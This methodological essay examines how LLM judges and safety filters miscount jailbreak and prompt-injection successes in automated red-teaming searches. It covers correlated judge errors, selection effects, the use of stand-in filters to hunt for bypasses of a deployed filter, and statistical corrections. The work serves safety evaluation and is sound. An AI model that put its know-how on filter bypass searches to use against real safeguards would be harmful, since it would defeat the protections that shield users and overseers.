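*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares four judges with two human raters on responses sampled from its experiments. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. The paper's main judge, Llama Guard 3, matched the human consensus on 92 of 97 responses, and all five errors were false positives. The strictest judge had ten false negatives, which made up most of its errors.

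Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, obtained 6,642 human labels and found that four judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

The difference in sampling explains at least part of this gap. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, since labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the budget. The sample therefore includes harmless responses that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged but none that it correctly passed. A second judge whose verdicts always matched StrongREJECT's would flag the whole sample and be exactly 50% accurate on it, however accurate it was on ordinary responses.

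The study therefore shows that these judges can't reliably separate another judge's real successes from its false alarms, which they would need to do to check a list of supposed bypasses. It doesn't show that they are close to guessing in general.

Its most worrying figure is the first judge's precision of 22%. Of the 6,642 responses this judge flagged, people rated only 1,437 as harmful. (The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful responses and 22% for the harmless ones. But it also reports that ratings became rarer from 1, harmless, to 5, which rules out a large harmful majority.) Some of the attacks had drawn up to 10,000 responses per request, so the judge had many chances to flag a harmless one. A judge that showed almost no bias on a sample of ordinary attacks in 2024 can evidently have very low precision on the output of a long search.

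### What a panel of judges adds

Using several judges can remove many false alarms if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each have 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. If a response counts as harmful only when at least four judges flag it, the panel has 92% recall and a 0.05% false-alarm rate. On the earlier set with 10 harmful responses in 1,000, precision would rise from 8% with one judge to about 95% with the panel.

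The rule works much less well when the judges have lower recall. If each judge had a recall of 70%, the panel would catch only 53% of harmful responses. And if all five judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one of them.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used judges from five companies to review 6,840 attempts that an automatic scorer had flagged in tests of Anthropic models. The five judges called 66.5%, 66.0%, 59.2%, 58.3% and 20.0% of these attempts harmful. Franco counted an attempt as confirmed only if at least four judges called it harmful, and 3,217 attempts (47%) met that threshold.

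These figures come from a revision that covers three models. One of the three judges on an earlier panel confirmed 99% to 100% of the items it judged, so the result effectively depended on a single vote.

The strict judge has a similar but smaller effect on the new panel. It votes no 80% of the time, and the other four must then all vote yes for the attempt to count as a success. Those four agree with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with the strict judge on only 53% to 59%. On the tests given to all three models, requiring four votes instead of one removed about a third of the successes, and requiring five removed about three quarters. Two of the models also swapped ranks as the required number of votes rose.

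Without human labels for these attempts, nobody can tell whether the strict judge misses a lot of harm or the other four raise many false alarms. If the strict judge is right, fewer than half of the 3,217 confirmed successes are real. Franco read a few unanimous cases and found no systematic overcounting, but the strict judge had also confirmed those cases.

Agreement among the other four judges doesn't show that they are right either. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. When every other judge was wrong about a response, the remaining one was usually wrong too. Judges from different companies may be trained on similar text and similar definitions of harm, so the calculation that assumes independent errors is a best case.

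The panel also receives only the responses that the first scorer flagged. As Franco notes, it can improve precision but can't recover anything the scorer missed. If the scorer has a recall of 80% and the panel confirms 92% of the harmful responses it receives, together they catch about 74% of all harmful responses. To estimate how many the scorer missed, a team would have to send the panel a random sample of unflagged responses too.

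### Human labels as the standard

All these checks treat the human label as correct, but people disagree. On JailbreakQR, the three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82. This measure resembles kappa but allows for several raters and for near misses between "failed" and "partial". *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a harder task, in which people and a judge decided whether a model had abandoned its position under pressure. On 30 shared examples, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a person. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so a better judge might not have scored any higher.

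Suppose two people each label 90% of responses correctly, with independent mistakes, and half of the responses are harmful. Their kappa with each other would be 0.64, and a perfect judge's kappa with either of them would be only 0.80. The majority vote of three such people would be right 97% of the time, so it would be a much better standard than the single annotator in the study by Broadwater and Broadwater.

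More votes don't help when all the raters lack the same knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues collected most of their labels from hired workers who had passed a ten-example quiz. That is probably enough for judging whether the model complied, which was the question the workers answered. The labeling guidelines allowed them to call a response harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions wouldn't work.

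Wu and colleagues used a stricter judge, SEAV, which divides a response into steps, checks each step by web search, and tests whether the steps are in a workable order. They tried it on 154 deliberately false model responses that sounded harmful. Five other judges counted 57% to 96% of these as successes, with StrongREJECT the highest, while SEAV counted 42%.

A test with harmless WikiHow guides suggests one reason. When Wu and colleagues reordered the steps so that they could not work, StrongREJECT changed only 1.5% of its positive verdicts, while SEAV changed 61%.

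SEAV also rejected 22% to 51% of the sampled responses labeled as successes in three public benchmarks, though none of the 77 from JailbreakQR. No expert decided whether SEAV or the original labels were right, and no one verified that all 154 false answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues describe the results as stable across judge models, but replacing Gemini with another model lowered the share of false answers that SEAV counted as successes from 42% to 18%.

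A response with correct steps may still omit the details someone would need. In a follow-up audit, a language model rated only 60% of the responses it assessed as specific enough to use. SEAV also costs about $200 per 1,000 responses, which is far too expensive for scoring every attempt in a long search. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen attacks on 313 requests for less than $1.

For some requests, the model should refuse even if its answer would be wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that a correctness test understates the problem for these requests, and suggest counting every answer other than a refusal as a failure. A report can avoid choosing between the two measures by giving both rates, one for compliance and one for content that would work.

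The second rate is hardest to obtain for the most serious requests. Testing a dangerous procedure may be illegal as well as unsafe, and experts may disagree about whether an untested one would work. StrongREJECT avoids this problem by using questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. SEAV needs public sources for its searches. Both are therefore least able to check responses that might give a wrongdoer information that isn't already easy to find.

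## What happens to a proxy score when a search selects on it

Researchers who check a judge against human labels learn how often it is right on one sample of responses. A search uses the judge, or a proxy score that takes less compute, to pick a few prompts out of thousands. The score is usually less accurate on those few, because a search that keeps the highest scores selects prompts the score overrates along with prompts that work.

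### How far the top score falls short

Suppose each prompt has a true value T, such as how harmful the response really is, and a proxy score Z. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

T = rZ + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is a standard normal variable independent of Z. (The variances of the two terms add up to r² + 1 − r² = 1, as they should.) E averages zero at every value of Z, so a prompt with a proxy score of z has an expected true value of rz.

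If r is 0.5, a prompt with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true value of 1. The gap between the top prompt's score and its expected true value widens as the list gets longer, because the highest score is more extreme. The best of 100 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.4 above. With r = 0.5, the expected true values are 1.25 and 2.2, so the longer list still yields a better prompt on average.

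The same algebra with T and Z exchanged shows that, on average, a share r² of a high score reflects the true value and the rest is error. At r = 0.5, error makes up three quarters of the top score.

### A weak score can still put tests in order

In their 2023 experiments on chatbots, Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between an offensiveness classifier's score for the prompt alone and its score for the prompt and reply together. The last column of the table shows each correlation multiplied by 4.4, which is the expected outcome for the top-scoring prompt among 100,000.

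| Pool | Correlation | Expected outcome (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated questions (1,000,000) | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| ConvAI2 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| Generated questions (500,000) | 0.46 | 2.0 |

The prompt with the worst reply among 100,000 would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. A value of 1.1 is higher than only about 85% of prompts, so the prompt the classifier scores highest may well get a harmless reply.

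Such a score can still save many queries. In the pool where the correlation was 0.24, random prompts failed 0.8% of the time. The normal model predicts a failure rate of about 3% for the 20,000 highest-scoring prompts, nearly four times as high. The fixed ranking in the experiment reached 7.8%. In the pool where the correlation was 0.46, the model predicts about 20%, and the ranking reached 41.5%.

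But counting the top 20,000 prompts in the first pool as failures without testing them would have been wrong for about 92% of them. Using the score to count failures puts every error into the result, whereas using it only to order the tests wastes one query per error, because the test then shows whether the prompt works.

The measured rates also show that the normal model is only a rough approximation. Real scores aren't normally distributed, and a correlation measured across a whole pool may not hold among its highest scores. Some of the agreement may also come from shared error, because the same classifier processed the prompt both times.

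### Eighteen bypasses and a thousand false alarms

A judge's yes/no verdicts have the same problem when bypasses are rare. Among the 100,000 prompts with 20 bypasses that always work, a judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 18 bypasses and about 1,000 other prompts, so its precision would be 1.8%. A team that tested every prompt with this judge would report a success rate of about 1% when the true rate is 0.02%.

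A second judge of equal quality could check the flagged responses. How much this helps depends almost entirely on whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

| Check | Bypasses still flagged | False alarms still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Second judge with independent errors | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Second judge that repeats half the false alarms | 16 | 500 | 3% |

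To reach a precision of 50%, the second judge could repeat no more than about 16 of the 1,000 false alarms.

Training a surrogate on the first judge's verdicts makes the problem worse. A first batch of 2,000 random prompts would contain about 20 false alarms and, on average, 0.4 real bypasses. If the false alarms are scattered at random, the surrogate learns nothing from them. But the judge may tend to misclassify responses in one tone, with a false-alarm rate of, say, 8% on the 10,000 prompts in that tone and much lower elsewhere. The surrogate will then direct the search to those prompts. Another 2,000 tests there would produce about 160 flagged prompts, an apparent lift of eight, but no more real bypasses than random sampling.

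False alarms also end the cold start too early. The search gets its first false alarm after about 100 random tests and its first real bypass after several thousand, so it begins to exploit a pattern long before it has seen a bypass.

### Findings that fail a stricter check

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, counted successes with both a loose test and a strict one. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. The target was an AI agent built on GPT-4o-mini, with simulated tools for files, email and the web. Under the loose test, any run that triggered an automatic detector was a "finding". Under the strict test, a confirmed attack also needed a causal chain, in which untrusted text contained an instruction, a dangerous action followed immediately, and the action succeeded.

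One configuration produced 26 findings, of which the stricter check confirmed five (19%). Another run produced only 10 findings but six confirmed attacks, so comparing the two by findings alone would have favored the run with fewer confirmed attacks. When Bhatt and colleagues added reward bonuses meant to steer a basic search toward real attacks, the findings rose from two to 18, but none passed the check.

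These results are good evidence that the number of raw findings is a poor measure of a search, but weaker evidence that selection itself lowered the precision, because the study has no random search with a similar number of findings to compare. Chance could also explain much of the rise from two findings to 18. Each of these runs used a single random seed, and when the team repeated one configuration with five seeds, the number of findings ranged from zero to 16. The search with bonuses also made 136 tool calls, compared with four without them, which gave the detector more to react to. In another set-up, the same bonuses reduced the findings from 16 to one.

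The strict check may reject a real attack if the dangerous action came a few steps later, so more than five of the 26 findings could have been genuine.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate was one that draws many responses and keeps those that a judge scores as most harmful. After a correction for the judge's precision, this attack had the lowest success rate of all those compared. The paper also tracked several attacks during optimisation and found no steady rise in how harmful people considered the responses. However, people labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged, which probably removed many of the weak early responses and made the trend look flatter.

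### A judge that the search never used

If a search has learned to exploit one judge's errors, its advantage should shrink when a different judge scores the results. Zymet and colleagues couldn't test this in their main comparison because they used the same judge to guide the search and score its results. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used Llama Guard to train several prompt-writing models and to guide a bandit that chose among them, but counted successes by matching refusal phrases on one benchmark and with the HarmBench classifier on another.

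The method still outperformed other methods on most of the models tested when the HarmBench classifier was the judge. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking, which here would mean exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. They argue that a search overfitted to Llama Guard would have failed under the other two measures.

This improves on scoring a search with its own reward, but the argument has gaps. The direct comparison between the bandit and random choice used only refusal phrases, which are a weak indicator of whether a response is harmful. Ziakas and colleagues also left out GPT-4o's verdicts because they found that it often classified successful attacks as harmless. They may be right, but dropping a judge that disagrees makes the agreement among the others less convincing.

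#### When the second judge shares the errors

A held-out judge can reveal only the errors it doesn't share with the search's own judge. Suppose each judge's score is the true value plus an error, with equal variance in each part, and the search selects prompts that its own judge scores 6 points above average. On average, 3 of those points are real and 3 are error. A held-out judge with independent errors would score the same prompts 3 points above average, which is correct. If the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the held-out judge would instead score them 3 + 0.56 × 3, or about 4.7, points above average, removing only 44% of the exaggeration. Even if none of the prompts had any real value, it would still score the selected ones above average.

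The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). They asked judges to pick the better of two responses and compared the answers with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the correlations among frontier judges on this benchmark.

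On a second dataset, on safety, the correlation was 0.60. The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting didn't help.

The effect on the list of 100,000 prompts depends on how the result carries over to much rarer errors. If the correlation stayed at 0.56, the second judge would repeat about 56% of the first judge's false alarms, slightly worse than the pessimistic case in the table. If the factor stayed at 7.7 instead, the two judges would share about 77 false alarms and the precision would be 17%. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from deciding whether one is harmful. A red team would need to measure the overlap on its own data.

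Choosing a judge from another company doesn't prevent shared errors. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between frontier judges and small open models was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. A team that wants a more independent check may therefore have to accept a less accurate judge.

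#### Adding more judges

The correction for grouped tests also applies to a panel of judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it, and 100 people had labelled each item. With ρ = 0.391, the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

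All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time. The test used ambiguous language questions and somewhat older models, so the percentages don't transfer to safety tests, but they show why Kohli considers unanimity much weaker evidence than it appears.

### When a stand-in filter agrees almost everywhere

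An outside team that can't see a deployed filter's scores may search against a public filter first. Suppose the two filters classify 100,000 ordinary prompts as follows.

| Prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmless, passed by both | 99,000 |
| Harmful, blocked by both | 890 |
| Harmful, passed by both | 10 |
| Harmful, passed only by the stand-in | 50 |
| Harmful, passed only by the real filter | 50 |

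The stand-in and the real filter agree on 99.9% of the prompts, mostly because nearly all the prompts are harmless and easy to classify. But the search selects harmful prompts that the stand-in passes. The real filter blocks 50 of these 60 prompts, so the two filters agree on only 17% of them.

The search also misses most of the harmful prompts that get past the real filter. The real filter passes 60, but the search discards 50 of them because the stand-in blocks them. Even if a team finds no bypass of the stand-in, the real filter could still pass dozens of harmful prompts.

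In practice, a search may also reach prompts unlike any in ordinary traffic. Two filters can agree on common kinds of text and still disagree on unusual text, because neither had many examples of it in training. The more a search concentrates on prompts that are rare in ordinary traffic, the less well the filters' agreement on that traffic predicts their agreement on those prompts.

The closest evidence concerns judges rather than filters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for one model's responses and 58% for another's, in samples balanced between harmful and harmless responses. A judge's validated accuracy on one chatbot may not hold for another, so agreement between filters on everyday prompts probably won't hold for the prompts a search finds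 either.

The team can estimate how many of the selected prompts pass the real filter by sending it a random sample of them. If 17 out of 100 pass, about 17% of the rest would probably pass too. To find harmful prompts that the stand-in blocks but the real filter lets through, the team would also need to send some of the prompts that the stand-in blocked.

### What the remedies cost

In the example with 1,018 flagged prompts, using a held-out judge takes the fewest resources. It needs 1,018 judge calls and no calls to the system under test, and it misses about two of the 18 real bypasses. But the team must keep the judge out of every decision about the search. If the team tries ten versions of a search and reports the one the held-out judge scores highest, it has selected on that judge's errors too.

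#### Fresh repeats

Sending each flagged prompt again takes another 1,018 queries. If the 1,000 false alarms came from chance variation in the responses or the judge, only about 10 would be flagged again, along with 16 of the 18 bypasses. If the judge misjudges responses on a certain subject every time, repeating the prompt reproduces the mistake, so repeats work best with a different judge.

Repeats can also miss real bypasses that work only sometimes. A bypass that succeeds on 30% of tries has a 27% chance of being flagged on a single repeat and a 79% chance of being flagged at least once in five repeats.

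The team should calculate success rates only from repeat tries made after it has selected the prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts each succeed on 5% of tries and the team tries each one ten times. At least one prompt will probably succeed four times or more, and the team might report it as 40% reliable. New tries of that prompt would bring the estimate back toward 5%.

The more flagged responses a request has, the more likely it is that at least one is real. If each had a 30% chance of being real, independently of the others, five would raise the chance to 83%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. This calculation is too optimistic when the judge repeats the same mistake on a request.

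#### Human review of both groups

Reviewers can estimate the judge's precision from a random sample of flagged responses, and how many bypasses it missed from a random sample of unflagged ones. If they review 200 of the 1,018 flagged responses and find four real bypasses, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of real bypasses among the flagged responses runs from about 6 to 51. Reviewing all 1,018 at two minutes each would take about 34 hours and would identify all 18 real bypasses.

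The two remaining bypasses are among nearly 99,000 unflagged responses, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing at least one. If the reviewers find none, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.3%, which still allows nearly 300 missed bypasses. That result would rule out large-scale misses by the judge, but it wouldn't show that the judge caught nearly all the bypasses.

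A held-out judge can reduce the number of responses people have to read. If its errors are independent of those made by the judge used in the search, people have about 26 responses to read, which takes less than an hour. If it repeats half of that judge's false alarms, they have about 516, which takes 17 hours.

#### Correcting the rate from labelled samples

A team that needs only a success rate can use the earlier correction for a judge's recall and false-alarm rate, which is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. Let θ be the true success rate, p the rate that the judge reports, q₁ its recall, and q₀ the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the reported rate is

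p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With the exact error rates for the 100,000 prompts, this gives (0.01018 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, or 0.02%, which is correct.

In practice the team has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate, which is approximately

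[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, which means the judge does little better than guessing. This instability comes from the denominator.

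With 1,000 labelled harmless responses, the team in the example can't use the correction to distinguish 20 bypasses from none, because the standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, 18 times the true rate. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms would leave a standard error of 0.036 points, which is still larger than the true rate.

The correction works much better when failures are common. Suppose the true failure rate is 20%, the same judge scores 1,000 responses, and people label a separate random sample of 200. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for an estimate from the 200 human labels alone.

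A team should compare the correction with human labels alone before using it, because the labels alone are sometimes more precise. If the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is above about 1.4%, even with unlimited judge scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

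#### Labels from the wrong responses

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled responses as on the tested ones, but it allows the share of successes to differ between the two sets. Gao's simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, does not allow for that difference. Gao measured a precision of 83.5% for the HarmBench classifier on responses of which about 45% were harmful, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 16%. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the classifier would label about 17% as harmful. Multiplying by the measured precision would give 14%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give the correct 1%.

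The correction formula assumes that the judge's error rates on ordinary responses also hold for the responses a search selects. A guided search can break this assumption because it may favor responses that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge detects 90% of real bypasses and has a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary responses but 10% on those the search selects. If none of the selected prompts is a real bypass, the measured success rate is 10%, and a correction based on the ordinary responses gives (0.10 − 0.01)/0.89, or 10.1%, although the true rate is zero.

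The team can avoid this by drawing the labelled responses at random from the search's output. It can then use a difference estimator, the basis of prediction-powered inference. This estimator takes the judge's rate over all the responses and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label in the sample. In the example, the judge's rate is on average 10 points too high, so the estimate is 10% − 10% = 0%. With 200 labels, its standard error is about 2 points.

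The extra work is labelling again for each search. A team can reuse Rogan–Gladen error rates for another target if it has good reason to think the judge behaves the same way there, while the difference estimator requires labels from the system under test. After a search has selected on the judge's verdicts, a team has little reason to assume that the old error rates still hold.
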